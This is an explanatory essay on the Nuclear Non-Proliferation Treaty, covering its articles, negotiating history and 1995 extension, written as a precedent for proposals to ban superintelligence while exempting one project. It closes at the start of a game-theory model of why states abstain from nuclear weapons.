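# Bans that exempt a few: the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and proposals for an exempt superintelligence project

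## What is a discriminatory ban, and what does the Non-Proliferation Treaty allow and forbid?

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, usually called the Non-Proliferation Treaty or NPT, opened for signature in 1968 and entered into force in 1970. It divides its parties into two classes. Five states (the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China) already had nuclear weapons when negotiators wrote the treaty, and it does not require them to give these up by any date. All the others promise not to acquire any. Nearly every state has joined.

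Some people who work on AI policy want to ban superintelligence, meaning AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks. Several of their proposals resemble the NPT in that nearly everyone would have to abstain, while one international project or a small group of states could continue developing it. The NPT is therefore the main precedent for judging whether states would accept such a ban, and on what conditions.

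### Three designs of ban

A prohibition regime is a set of international rules, with means of enforcement, that bars states, private actors or both from an activity. *Global prohibition regimes*, by the political scientist Ethan Nadelmann (1990), examines the norms that outlaw piracy, slavery, drug trafficking and similar activities in both international law and national criminal law. Prohibition regimes differ in whom they exempt.

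The simplest kind of ban exempts nobody. A clear example among weapons treaties is the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997. Its first article, which the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) reproduces as *Article I*, commits each party "never under any circumstances" to develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, keep, transfer or use chemical weapons. Some parties had large stocks when they joined but got no special status, because the same article requires every party to destroy the chemical weapons and production plants it owns. A new party has 30 days to make its declarations to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which checks compliance, according to an outline of the Convention in the OPCW's *Article I*.

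In July 2023, OPCW (2023) confirmed that the United States, the last party with a declared stockpile, had finished destroying its chemical weapons, 26 years after the Convention entered into force. Members had destroyed 72,304 tonnes in total. The Convention has 193 members, and the four states outside it are Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan (Rozei 2023, *U.S. Completes Landmark CWC Destruction*). Equal rules have not ensured full compliance, and when the OPCW confirmed the destruction, its director-general, Fernando Arias, also mentioned recent uses of toxic chemicals as weapons.

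The NPT follows a second design, which exempts the states that already had the weapons. This makes it a discriminatory regime, meaning a prohibition regime that allows a few named states to do what it forbids most states to do. An authorised possessor is a state or body that the rules allow to hold or develop the forbidden thing. "Discriminatory" describes the form of the rules and does not settle whether they do more harm than good. Someone can think that the NPT discriminates and that it makes the world safer.

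A ban can also exempt a single institution that states own together. States would give up the activity at home and leave it to this body, roughly as the United States proposed in 1946 for the dangerous parts of atomic energy. Formally, this treats states alike, since none of them may act alone. The arrangement comes close to the chemical weapons model if every member has a real say in running the body, but if three or four governments control it, the excluded states will see little difference from a discriminatory regime.

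Exempting some states from a ban changes its compliance cost, which is what a state gives up by obeying it, above all influence over its rivals and safety from them. A state that destroys its nerve gas under the Chemical Weapons Convention can expect its rivals to do the same, if they have joined and are honest. Under the NPT, a state may have to renounce nuclear weapons while a rival legally keeps them.

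### The treaty, article by article

The NPT has a preamble and eleven articles, which the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) publishes in full as *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*. Most of the treaty depends on a definition in Article IX, under which a nuclear-weapon state is one that had manufactured and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five states met that test, and no later explosion can add a sixth. Every other party is a non-nuclear-weapon state. The definition applies whether or not a state has consented to the treaty. France and China met it from the start but joined only in 1992, as the nuclear policy analyst Sara Kutchesfahani (2018) notes in *The NPT at 50*.

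Articles I and II contain the ban. Article I forbids the five nuclear-weapon states to transfer nuclear weapons, or control over them, "to any recipient whatsoever", or to help a non-nuclear-weapon state make or obtain them. Since the clause on help mentions only non-nuclear-weapon states, one nuclear-weapon state may still help another with its designs. Article II forbids all other parties to receive, make or otherwise acquire the weapons, or to seek help in making them. Both articles also cover "other nuclear explosive devices", so a state cannot avoid the ban by saying its bomb is for a peaceful use such as digging canals. In return, Article V promised cheap access to any peaceful benefits of nuclear explosions. Little came of this, and the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT) at a Glance* describes the article as effectively obsolete.

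Article III requires safeguards, which are accounting and inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to verify that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. Each non-nuclear-weapon state must conclude a safeguards agreement with the agency and bring it into force within eighteen months of the start of negotiations. The safeguards then apply to all the uranium, thorium and plutonium in its peaceful nuclear activities, wherever these take place. The article does not require the five nuclear-weapon states to open their own facilities to inspectors. However, no party, including the five, may export nuclear material, or specialised equipment for processing it, to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless safeguards will cover the material. This rule also applies to sales to states outside the treaty, because the wording does not limit it to buyers that have joined.

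Article IV offers the non-nuclear-weapon states their main material benefit. It gives all parties an "inalienable right" to use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes "without discrimination", as long as they respect Articles I and II, and commits them all to facilitating the exchange of equipment and knowledge. The treaty mentions discrimination only here and in the article on peaceful explosions, never in connection with weapons. Article IV sets no limit on enriching uranium or separating plutonium, although both processes can produce reactor fuel or bomb material. On a plain reading, the treaty therefore allows a non-nuclear-weapon state to come fairly close to having a weapon while under inspection.

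Under Article VI every party, including the five, must "pursue negotiations in good faith" on an early end to the arms race, on nuclear disarmament, and on a treaty for general and complete disarmament. Kutchesfahani observes that the article leaves open when disarmament should begin, who would verify it and what should happen if the five keep their weapons, and that the treaty does not stop them from modernising what they have. She also notes that no article provides the assurances about their safety that the non-nuclear-weapon states had asked for throughout the negotiations. Many of these states came to rely instead on security guarantees outside the treaty, in which a stronger state promises to defend another, often with nuclear weapons.

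Article VIII makes the treaty very hard to amend. An amendment needs the votes of a majority of the parties, including all five nuclear-weapon states and every party then on the IAEA's Board of Governors. If 190 of the treaty's 191 parties voted to move the 1967 date, France alone could block the change by voting against it. The same majority must then ratify the amendment, which binds only the parties that ratify it. The article also provides for review conferences, normally held every five years, at which parties assess the treaty and seek a consensus document.

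Article X allows a party to withdraw if it decides for itself that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must give three months' notice to the other parties and the UN Security Council, and explain which events it means. Kutchesfahani writes that the notice period was supposed to give the Security Council time to respond, but the article attaches no penalty to a state that leaves and then builds a bomb. This is a real weakness because the generous terms of Article IV allow a state to acquire much of the necessary skill and material while it is a member, then withdraw and finish the work.

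Article X originally set the treaty's term at 25 years, after which a majority of the parties would decide on its extension. On 11 May 1995 they extended it indefinitely.

| Subject | The five nuclear-weapon states | Non-nuclear-weapon states |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons (Articles I, II) | May not transfer them to anyone or help non-nuclear-weapon states to get them | May not make, receive or otherwise acquire them |
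| Safeguards (III) | No inspections required at home; exports only under safeguards | Inspections of all peaceful nuclear material; exports only under safeguards |
| Peaceful technology (IV) | Right to use it, duty to facilitate exchange | The same |
| Disarmament (VI) | Duty to negotiate in good faith | The same |
| Amendment (VIII) | Each can block it | Can block it only while on the IAEA board |
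| Withdrawal (X) | Three months' notice with reasons | The same |

### Members, outsiders and one departure

The treaty has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). That figure includes the Holy See, Palestine and, more doubtfully, North Korea, as Hiroshima for Peace's *Nuclear Non-Proliferation* explains. Four UN members have never joined: South Sudan, which became independent in 2011 and has no nuclear weapons; India and Pakistan, which have tested them; and Israel, which most observers believe has them. Because of the treaty's 1967 cutoff, India, Pakistan and Israel could join only as non-nuclear-weapon states, which would mean dismantling their arsenals and accepting safeguards. The Arms Control Association notes that South Africa joined on those terms in 1991.

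Nine states have nuclear weapons, but the NPT recognises only five as nuclear-weapon states, so the treaty's two classes no longer match the world's arsenals. *North Korea not bound by nuclear non-proliferation treaty, UN envoy says* (Blackburn, 2026) cites a Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimate that the nine had 12,241 warheads in January 2025. The United States and Russia held nearly 90% of them.

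North Korea is the only party that has announced its withdrawal and gone through with it. It gave notice on 12 March 1993, then suspended the notice one day before it would have taken effect. On 10 January 2003 it declared that its withdrawal would take effect the next day. According to the Arms Control Association, North Korea argued that it had already served all but one day of the three-month notice period a decade earlier. The UN Secretary-General urged it to reconsider in a *Statement attributable to the Spokesman for the Secretary-General*, which noted that no party had left in the treaty's 33 years. Three years later North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon.

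The parties have never agreed on whether North Korea's withdrawal was valid, so some counts give 190 members and others 191. Blackburn reports that in May 2026 North Korea's UN envoy, Kim Song, said the country would not be bound by the treaty "under any circumstances whatsoever".

Iran could also leave the treaty. In mid-November 2026, Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) described an intense argument inside the country after American and Israeli attacks on it. On 23 November, the Russian newspaper Parlamentskaya Gazeta (2026) reported that Ebrahim Azizi, who chairs the Iranian parliament's national security committee, had said members would quickly pass a withdrawal law once the leadership decided on one.

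### Whether the five have a right to their weapons

In February 2007 the British government wanted to renew Trident, its submarine-based nuclear force. Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, said the plan made it hard to tell other countries that nuclear deterrents were no good for them. When a member of parliament asked Prime Minister Tony Blair about this, Blair answered, according to Johnson (2007), that the NPT gives Britain the right to possess nuclear weapons. Disarmament Diplomacy's *Blair wins Trident vote* (2007) accused him of misinforming Parliament.

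The treaty's wording favors Blair's critics. No article states a right to possess nuclear weapons. Article IX only defines a nuclear-weapon state "for the purposes of this Treaty", and the one right that the drafters called inalienable concerns peaceful nuclear energy. The preamble also names the liquidation of all existing stockpiles as a goal, which is hard to reconcile with a permanent entitlement. But Blair's position has some basis, because no article forbids the five from possessing the weapons either, and states can generally do what no rule of international law forbids. The most defensible reading is probably that the treaty tolerates the five arsenals pending disarmament but sets no deadline for it.

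The 1995 extension made this gap more important because it removed the treaty's expiry date without setting a deadline for disarmament. At the 2026 review conference, an early draft of the final document included the principle that indefinite extension does not imply indefinite possession of nuclear weapons. According to the United Nations account, the drafters had removed or weakened that language by the fourth version. The conference then became the third in a row to close without adopting a final document, though the dispute that finally prevented agreement was mainly about Iran.

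### What a ban on superintelligence would forbid

In practice, a ban on superintelligence would have to forbid or control the training of certain models, since a model acquires most of its abilities in training. Its drafters would have to define what they were banning, a difficulty the NPT's drafters could avoid. The NPT has worked without a definition of a nuclear weapon because a nuclear explosion is hard to mistake for anything else, and inspectors can weigh uranium and plutonium. No comparable event would show when an AI system had surpassed people at every cognitive task. Tests might reveal it, but only after somebody had already built the forbidden system.

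One answer is a compute threshold. If training a model would take more than a set number of arithmetic operations, the rules forbid it or require supervision. Inspectors could estimate the number from the chips in a data centre and the hours they run. But the number of operations is only an indirect measure of a model's ability. As training methods improve, developers get more out of the same number of operations, so the limit would have to fall over time. An amendment rule like Article VIII would suit such a treaty badly, because any one of a few privileged states could block a change.

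A ban of this kind could bind everyone, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does, or it could allow one developer, or a few, to continue as the exempt project. One reason to consider an exemption is that some people who fear superintelligence also hope it might advance medicine or science, and would rather postpone it than give it up. If anyone is to find out whether it can be made safe, the rules have to specify who. Another reason is fear of cheating. If a state or company broke the ban in secret, the others might want a lawful project already under way.

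The NPT exempted the states that had already exploded a nuclear bomb. Fair or not, this criterion recognized that those states had weapons they would not have surrendered. If superintelligence were banned before anyone had built it, the ban's drafters would have to choose the exempt project on other grounds, such as technical lead or broad international ownership. They would also have to persuade every other state to forgo a technology that nobody yet had.

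## Why did states without nuclear weapons sign an unequal treaty?

In 1958 Frank Aiken, the Irish foreign minister, made the first proposal for a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. It offered nothing in return to the states that would have to forgo them. Aiken thought they needed no further incentive, because a world with fewer nuclear powers would be safer for them too. Many governments disagreed, and over the next ten years they asked for technology, disarmament, a time limit and protection in exchange for their signatures. They got some of what they wanted on each.

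### From Aiken's proposal to a demand for balance

On 17 October 1958 Aiken submitted a draft resolution to the UN General Assembly that would only have set up a committee to study the danger of nuclear weapons spreading. He withdrew it two weeks later because no NATO country would back it, according to NuclearPolicy101's *International Nuclear Controls* (2021), a set of lecture notes on the treaty's history. The United States was then deploying nuclear artillery with its European allies, keeping the warheads itself while the allied armies held the guns. Critics doubted that American control was complete.

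Aiken returned with new versions of his proposal in the following years. He argued that a state that suddenly acquired nuclear weapons was pushing a gun through a neighbour's window, and that the neighbours might treat this as an act of war. A small nuclear power could also draw the great powers into a nuclear conflict. He thought time was short because power reactors produce plutonium, and governments that had them would come under pressure at home to build bombs. Aiken conceded that non-nuclear states might find it discriminatory to admit inspectors when the nuclear powers did not, but he thought they should welcome inspections as a trial for later checks on the superpowers. He also did not want to make superpower disarmament a condition, since the world had already lived with the danger from the superpowers' weapons for years.

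Both superpowers judged these resolutions by their effect on NATO. In 1959 the Soviet Union opposed Aiken's text because it allowed American weapons in Europe as long as the United States kept control of them. In 1960 the United States objected to a stricter text, which would have hampered its nuclear cooperation with Britain and its plan for a Multilateral Force, a jointly run NATO fleet armed with nuclear missiles. The Soviet Union supported this stricter text. In December 1961 the General Assembly unanimously adopted a version that both could accept. It called for an agreement under which nuclear states would not give up control of their weapons or pass on the information needed to make them, and other states would not make or acquire them. Articles I and II of the NPT follow this outline.

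In the same month the Assembly adopted a Swedish resolution to ask non-nuclear states under what conditions they would renounce nuclear weapons. Sixty-two governments replied in 1962. Most wanted particular neighbours, or their whole region, to make the same promise. Several, including Italy, also wanted the superpowers to stop building up their arsenals. NuclearPolicy101 treats the Swedish inquiry as a break with Aiken, because it implied that a state could reasonably build a bomb unless it got something for holding back. That interpretation fits Italy's demand, but Aiken's own treaty would have met the most common condition, that neighbours abstain too.

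In 1965 the UN General Assembly accepted the demand for compensation. India and Sweden proposed in June that a non-proliferation agreement be combined with measures to cap the superpowers' arms race. In November the Assembly adopted resolution 2028, which set five principles for the treaty. The treaty was to have no loopholes, contain an "acceptable balance" of obligations between nuclear and non-nuclear powers, be a step towards disarmament, have workable provisions to make it effective, and leave regional treaties intact. The resolution did not define an acceptable balance, so each government could judge the drafts by its own idea of one. Brazil did so in April 1968, when it told other UN members that the superpowers' text lacked such a balance.

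### The superpowers' draft

Most of the bargaining took place in Geneva, in the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee, which the United States and the Soviet Union chaired jointly. NATO and the Warsaw Pact had five seats each, and the other eight went to Brazil, Burma, Egypt, Ethiopia, India, Mexico, Nigeria and Sweden. For several years the talks made little progress because of the Multilateral Force, a proposed NATO fleet armed with nuclear missiles. The United States dropped the fleet once it was clear that West Germany and other allies had little enthusiasm for it. In the autumn of 1966, the superpowers found wording that let American weapons stay in allied countries under American control.

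The Soviet government wanted the treaty largely out of concern about West Germany. The historian Leopoldo Nuti gives this concern more weight than some recent scholarship does (Maddux and Macdonald 2017, *Article Review Forum 68*). American officials at the time thought Soviet motives had widened to include China's bomb and the 1967 war in the Middle East. Their analysis appears in a formerly secret history of the negotiations released by the State Department (2018).

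An American working draft of the treaty from April 1967 shows the superpowers' starting position. It accompanied Malin (1967), *The Non-Proliferation Treaty and Germany*, a background paper for President Lyndon Johnson's trip to Germany that month. The ban and the definition of a nuclear-weapon state were already close to their final form. But the treaty was to last forever, and it had no article on disarmament, only a declared intention in the preamble to end the arms race. The right to peaceful nuclear energy was a paragraph in the safeguards article. The superpowers presented identical drafts at Geneva in August 1967, with the safeguards article blank, and fuller versions in January and March 1968. Most of what the non-nuclear states won entered the text in those months.

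### Technology and disarmament

Mexico proposed the provisions that became Articles IV to VII, on peaceful nuclear energy, peaceful explosions, disarmament and regional nuclear-free zones. The two chairmen then rewrote them.

Support for Article IV came from countries at different stages of development. Nigeria, Mexico and Ethiopia had no nuclear power programmes but insisted that the treaty not leave them permanently behind in any field of knowledge. West Germany and Japan were working on fast breeder reactors, which can produce more plutonium than they consume, and feared that inspectors would steal their industrial secrets. These states obtained a broad right to peaceful nuclear energy and a rule that safeguards must avoid hampering economic or technological development. The United States and Britain offered to accept inspections of their own peaceful activities to make the safeguards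 look less one-sided.

The treaty did not give non-nuclear states a right to be supplied with nuclear technology or material. Spain wanted it to mention "the entire technology of reactors and fuels", Mexico wanted a duty to give nuclear aid, and Italy wanted assured supplies of nuclear material. All three proposals failed, as did the attempt by Brazil and India to keep the right to build nuclear explosives for peaceful purposes. Secretary of State Dean Rusk told Brazil's foreign minister that he could not see how an explosive able to move a mountain differed from one able to remove a city. Article V instead offered peaceful nuclear explosions as a service, with the nuclear-weapon states keeping the devices.

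American officials knew that Article IV would let members come close to building a bomb. Australia worried that India or Japan might suddenly leave the treaty, and asked how far towards a bomb it could go itself while remaining a member. The United States replied in May 1968 that enriching uranium or stockpiling fissionable material for a peaceful programme would not violate Article II if safeguards applied, but building a prototype explosive would. NuclearPolicy101 reports that in the same month the State Department's policy planners predicted that a number of nations would be able to detonate a bomb within a year of withdrawing. The superpowers evidently thought wide membership was worth this risk.

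States without nuclear weapons got less of what they asked for on disarmament. Egypt wanted a definite statement of what the nuclear powers would do with their existing weapons. Spain asked for an obligation to destroy them. Brazil proposed putting the savings from disarmament into a UN fund for developing countries. Sweden made the most successful proposal, and its February 1968 wording became the core of Article VI, the duty to negotiate in good faith. Another Swedish amendment added the goal of banning all nuclear tests to the preamble.

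Neither superpower would accept a timetable or a list of specific measures, partly because they could not agree on what to list. American negotiators explained this to Romania's deputy foreign minister, George Macovescu, in March 1968. He accepted it and asked for a firmer duty to disarm, and the Americans pointed him to the Swedish wording. When the UN General Assembly commended the treaty that June, it said in a non-binding resolution that effective disarmament measures must follow "as soon as possible".

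### A time limit and a promise of protection

Several governments opposed a permanent treaty because they expected to need leverage later. Italy wanted a time limit to press the superpowers to disarm, and Switzerland argued that non-nuclear states should not commit themselves indefinitely while they waited. According to a report that reached Washington, the West German chancellor, Kurt Georg Kiesinger, wanted a limit of perhaps 15 years to make the treaty acceptable to his own party. In January 1968 the Soviet delegation proposed an initial term of 25 years for the treaty, after which a conference would decide by majority whether to extend it indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods.

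The American draft would have given each party a right to leave after this conference, but the Soviet version omitted it. As a result, a majority could extend the treaty for everyone in 1995, and a party that disagreed would have to use the ordinary withdrawal clause. Italy tried to restore a right to leave every 25 years, and Nigeria wanted an explicit right to leave if the treaty's disarmament aims were "being frustrated", but neither succeeded. The non-nuclear states did win regular opportunities to complain, because a majority of parties could call a review conference every five years. The Soviet delegation had wanted to give the nuclear powers a veto over this.

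Non-nuclear states gained less from their demand for protection than from their other demands. They wanted a promise of help if someone attacked them with nuclear weapons, and a promise by the nuclear powers not to use such weapons against them. Brazil's representative argued that no public would understand a government that gave up its means of deterrence without lasting assurances against attack or nuclear blackmail.

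The superpowers could not agree on the promise not to use nuclear weapons against states without them. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, proposed protecting only states with no nuclear weapons on their territory, which left out West Germany and other American allies. The American version covered every non-nuclear party unless it took part in an armed attack with a nuclear power's help. A Soviet diplomat, Yuli Vorontsov, explained in February 1968 that his country's military would not give up the option of striking West Germany while American nuclear weapons were there. He asked how Americans would feel if they could not use nuclear weapons on a Cuba that hosted Soviet ones. The two governments then dropped the subject from their joint proposal.

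That left Security Council resolution 255 of 19 June 1968, which NTI, an American organisation that works on nuclear risks, describes as accompanying the treaty. In it the Council recognised that a nuclear attack or threat against a non-nuclear state would require immediate action, above all by its own nuclear-armed permanent members. It also welcomed statements by the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain that they intended to assist a victim that had joined the treaty. This did not guarantee help, because each of the three could veto Council action, including action against itself or an ally, and none had promised any particular kind of help. When the three presented their plan in Geneva, Sweden's representative said that the mountain had laboured and brought forth a mouse, meaning that the plan offered little.

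The superpowers made concessions on procedure, access to technology and the wording of promises, but they refused every proposal that would have required them to limit their arsenals by a set date or restricted how they could use their weapons.

They were also in a hurry, because the non-nuclear states had arranged their own conference for August 1968 and Washington feared it would give opponents a chance to make unacceptable demands. The UN General Assembly therefore took up the treaty in the spring. Finland's representative told the Assembly that the debate had lasted nearly five weeks and that more than seventy delegations had spoken. On 12 June, 95 states voted in favour, 4 voted against and 21 abstained, according to the Assembly's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (1968). Brazil, Argentina and Algeria were among those that abstained. The treaty opened for signature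 on 1 July.

### West Germany, Sweden, India and Tunisia

West Germany had already promised its allies in 1954 not to produce nuclear weapons, so the treaty required it to give up less than it might seem. Its government cared about having a share in NATO's nuclear defence and a possible bargaining chip in talks on German reunification. Malin's paper traced all the German objections to an unspoken reluctance to give up access to nuclear arms forever without some progress on reunification. In December 1966 the West German ambassador in Washington complained that the draft would close off every option for taking part in nuclear defence (Wilson Center, *Memorandum of Conversation with West German Ambassador Heinrich Knappstein*, 1966). The Americans had made matters worse by agreeing on a text with Moscow before consulting their allies.

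The United States answered with written interpretations. On its reading, the treaty covered bombs and warheads but not the missiles or aircraft that carry them. Allies could still plan nuclear defence together and keep American weapons on their soil. If they decided to go to war, the treaty would no longer apply. A future European federation could inherit the nuclear status of one of its members. American diplomats gave these interpretations to the Soviet delegation, which did not comment on them, and Rusk assured a leading Christian Democrat that there would be no treaty if Moscow rejected them. West Germany also worried that NATO members could leave the alliance from 1969 while the NPT would last for 25 years. Eugene Rostow, a senior State Department official, replied that a fundamental change in NATO's security guarantee would justify withdrawing from the treaty.

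This satisfied few people in Bonn. The finance minister, Franz Josef Strauß, had told Kiesinger in 1967 that West Germany could not join while he was in the cabinet. One American diplomat reported that not one of the country's fifty or sixty top politicians and officials supported the treaty, according to the Wilson Center's *The Federal Republic of Germany and the NPT, 1967-1969*. Yet many thought they had no real choice, because the Soviet Union, their own allies and nearly all other European states wanted them to sign. Willy Brandt, then foreign minister, argued that the policy of détente with the East would not be credible unless West Germany signed. The coalition could not agree, and West Germany signed only on 28 November 1969, after an election had made Brandt chancellor. It ratified the treaty in 1975. It joined mostly because of the alliance, which provided a substitute for a German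 bomb and made it hard to refuse.

Sweden belonged to no alliance and was still working on its own nuclear option in the 1960s. It had started the 1961 inquiry into what non-nuclear states would accept. A treaty that bound its neighbours would remove one of the main reasons for a Swedish bomb, but Sweden also wanted the superpowers to disarm. In October 1967 its chief negotiator, Alva Myrdal, said that smaller, more defenceless nations could renounce "the most powerful weaponry that has ever been produced by man" only on that condition.

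Sweden signed in August 1968 without any such disarmament. It had improved Article VI and the preamble, but it had failed to put peaceful nuclear explosions fully under international control, and American nuclear weapons remained in West Germany. For Sweden, the promise that most of its neighbours would abstain from nuclear weapons probably outweighed these disappointments. Sweden could expect that building its own bomb would give others a reason to build theirs.

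That calculation did not work for India, because the neighbour it feared was China, which had exploded its first nuclear device in October 1964, early enough to count as a nuclear-weapon state. In April 1967 the Indian foreign minister, M. C. Chagla, said that India could have exploded a bomb as China had done, and that its restraint would now leave it worse off than a country that had shown none. India also opposed international inspections and wanted to keep the right to peaceful explosives. Its delegates argued that the real danger was the growth of existing arsenals, and that the spread of weapons to new countries was only a consequence of it.

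It is hard to see what the superpowers could have offered India. It lost interest in the Security Council assurances, although one of its diplomats hinted in January 1968 that secret promises from both superpowers might persuade it not to campaign against the treaty. Henry Owen, who headed the State Department's planning staff, expected India to demand a term of only five years and separate guarantees from Washington and Moscow. He thought the treaty could survive without India and suggested accepting its absence gracefully. The Americans partly followed this advice. They still wanted India's signature but would not delay the treaty to get it. India stayed out, and in 1974 it exploded a nuclear device made with a Canadian reactor and American heavy water, both supplied for peaceful use. Many years later it received an exemption from the rules on nuclear trade.

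Tunisia had no nuclear option to give up. President Habib Bourguiba told the General Assembly in September 1967 that his country was unhappy to renounce the right to nuclear weapons, but that it was too poor ever to acquire them and could only be truly secure in a disarmed world. A state in this position gave up almost nothing militarily by signing. Any neighbour that joined would be a little less dangerous, and Article IV might bring some technical help. Tunisia signed in 1968, although the treaty addressed its complaint about the superpowers' weapons only through the commitment in Article VI to negotiate on disarmament.

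The treaty had 57 parties by the end of 1970 (Squassoni 2021, *The Next Fifty Years of Nuclear Proliferation*). Many signatories, like Tunisia, had little capacity to build a bomb, so the number of signatures exaggerates how much restraint the treaty produced in its early years. For states that could have built one, such as West Germany and Sweden, the main gain was that their rivals would renounce the bomb too, and the superpowers had an interest in holding those rivals to their word. Joining also created a new risk, because breaking the promise gave other states a solid basis for coercive action (CSSS 2019, *A Short History of the NPT Review Process, 1970-2000*).

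### Why France and China could stay away until 1992

Two of the five states that the treaty recognised as nuclear powers took no part in writing it. According to another part of the history the State Department (2018) released, President Charles de Gaulle of France regarded the Geneva committee as a propaganda exercise and wanted direct talks among the five, but the others refused. France left its seat on the committee empty. It was building up its own arsenal and had helped Israel with nuclear technology.

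China's objections were more fundamental. Its government called the draft a landmark in American and Soviet collusion against China. It said the superpowers wanted to deprive other countries of the right to develop nuclear weapons and then place those countries under a "nuclear umbrella". The government in Beijing also did not hold China's seat at the United Nations until 1971.

The treaty could survive without France and China because they would have kept their nuclear weapons even as members. They also could not stop it from taking effect, which required ratification only by the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and forty other states. The Brazilian diplomat João Augusto de Araújo Castro remarked in 1968 that the treaty served French and Chinese interests by keeping their prospective rivals, Germany and Japan, from developing nuclear weapons. The treaty would have suffered far more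 damage if Germany or Japan had stayed out.

The absence of France and China still weakened the treaty, because its limits on nuclear aid and exports did not bind them until they joined. Brazil cited China's absence as one reason the treaty would be impossible to enforce, and India could point out that China, its main adversary, had promised nothing. China joined in March 1992 and France in August. By then the Soviet Union had collapsed, ending the partnership against China that Beijing had denounced. Membership also gave each country a veto over amendments.

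### The decision of 1995

The conference to decide the treaty's future met in New York from 17 April to 12 May 1995. Before it opened, some developing countries said that the treaty would expire. Graham, an American arms control lawyer, disputed this in *The Duration of the Nuclear NonProliferation Treaty*, citing the text and the negotiating history. The text supports Graham, because Article X let the majority choose only how long to extend the treaty and did not mention letting it lapse.

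Even so, the non-nuclear states had a stronger position than at any time since 1968. The nuclear-weapon states wanted to make the treaty permanent and needed a majority to do so. Indonesia and other non-aligned countries preferred renewable periods of 25 years, which would have given the parties another chance to decide at the end of each period. The Acronym Institute, a British disarmament organisation, explains that the parties held their regular five-year review at the same conference. Delegates could therefore discuss the nuclear powers' record on disarmament while deciding whether to make the treaty permanent.

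By early May more than a hundred states had sponsored a Canadian resolution for indefinite extension, enough for a majority. The conference president, the Sri Lankan diplomat Jayantha Dhanapala, wanted to avoid a vote that would put the minority's opposition on record. He worked out a set of linked decisions, which his memoir of the conference, UNIDIR's *Multilateral Diplomacy and the NPT* (2023), reprints as "the package". On 11 May the parties agreed without a vote that the treaty "shall continue in force indefinitely" (quoted by UNODA).

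The package contained two further decisions, one of which strengthened the review process. Conferences would take place every five years without a majority having to request them, and preparatory meetings in the preceding years would deal with substance as well as procedure. The other decision set out principles and objectives for disarmament and non-proliferation. It called for a treaty banning all nuclear tests, to be completed by the end of 1996, early negotiations on a ban on producing fissile material for weapons, and "systematic and progressive efforts" by the nuclear-weapon states to reduce their arsenals. This decision was more specific than Article VI, but only the test ban had a deadline.

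Arab states, led by Egypt, would not accept a permanent treaty while Israel remained outside it with nuclear weapons. To win their acquiescence, the United States, Russia and Britain sponsored a resolution on the Middle East. It called for practical steps towards a regional zone free of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and urged every state in the region outside the NPT to join. It did not name Israel or set a deadline. Shortly before the conference, the five nuclear-weapon states had also tried to answer the old complaint about protection by issuing separate declarations that they would not use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear parties, most of them with exceptions. The Security Council took note of these declarations in resolution 984 on 11 April. Non-nuclear states had wanted a binding treaty but did not get one.

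Craig and Ruzicka (2013) argue in *The Nonproliferation Complex* that the non-nuclear states wasted their best opportunity to press for disarmament. The Cold War had been the main excuse for delaying it, and the Cold War was over. The conference could have threatened to abandon non-proliferation unless the nuclear powers met their obligations, or it could have renewed the treaty for a limited time. Craig and Ruzicka add that Western research institutes and advocacy groups favoured making the treaty permanent partly because their funding depended on it.

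Their case for a limited renewal is stronger than their case for threatening to end the treaty. A non-nuclear state that helped to end the treaty would have released its own rivals from their promises, and the nuclear powers knew this. A fixed-term extension was less risky, because the ban would have stayed in force while the parties kept the right to decide again. Supporters of a permanent treaty replied that an expiry date would itself be destabilising, since states might prepare for the day their neighbours were free to build weapons. That was a serious argument in 1995, when memories of Iraq's secret weapons programme were fresh, although a 25-year extension would have put the danger a long way off.

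These promises were only partly kept. The test-ban treaty opened for signature on schedule in September 1996, but it has never entered into force. There is still no treaty on fissile material and no weapons-free zone in the Middle East, and both failures contributed to later disputes among the parties. Because the extension did not depend on any of these promises, breaking one could not reopen it. A dissatisfied state could no longer vote against renewing the treaty, though it could still refuse to approve the final document of a review conference or leave the treaty.

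## What held the regime together: the treaty's terms, side deals or pressure?

In 1963, when four states had nuclear weapons, President John F. Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 might have them in the 1970s. Only five more states have acquired and kept them since, although dozens have the money and skill to build a bomb, according to *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* (2021), an analysis by CSIS, a Washington research institute. The NPT's terms do not obviously explain this restraint, since they gave members modest benefits and set no penalty for leaving.

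Some scholars regard the treaty as a bargain that most states found good enough. Others see a cartel of nuclear powers that imposed its terms on everyone else. Private deals, above all the superpowers' security guarantees, may also have done much to hold the regime together. The political scientist Daniel Verdier combined these explanations in one mathematical model, which predicts what would make each kind of state forgo nuclear weapons.

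### The price of abstaining

*Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime* (Verdier, 2008) treats the regime as a set of contracts in which the nuclear powers are the buyers and every other state can sell them its right to build nuclear weapons. What a state asks in return depends on how much it wants the weapons.

The model starts with two neighbouring rivals. The intensity of their rivalry is z, and the cost of building nuclear weapons is c. If neither state arms, each gets 0. If only one arms, it gains influence over the other and gets z − c, while its unarmed neighbour gets −z. If both arm, neither gains influence over the other, and each gets −c.

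When z is larger than c, arming improves a state's result by z − c whatever its rival does. The result moves from 0 to z − c if the rival abstains, and from −z to −c if the rival arms. Both states therefore arm, although both would be better off if neither did, a situation known as a prisoner's dilemma.

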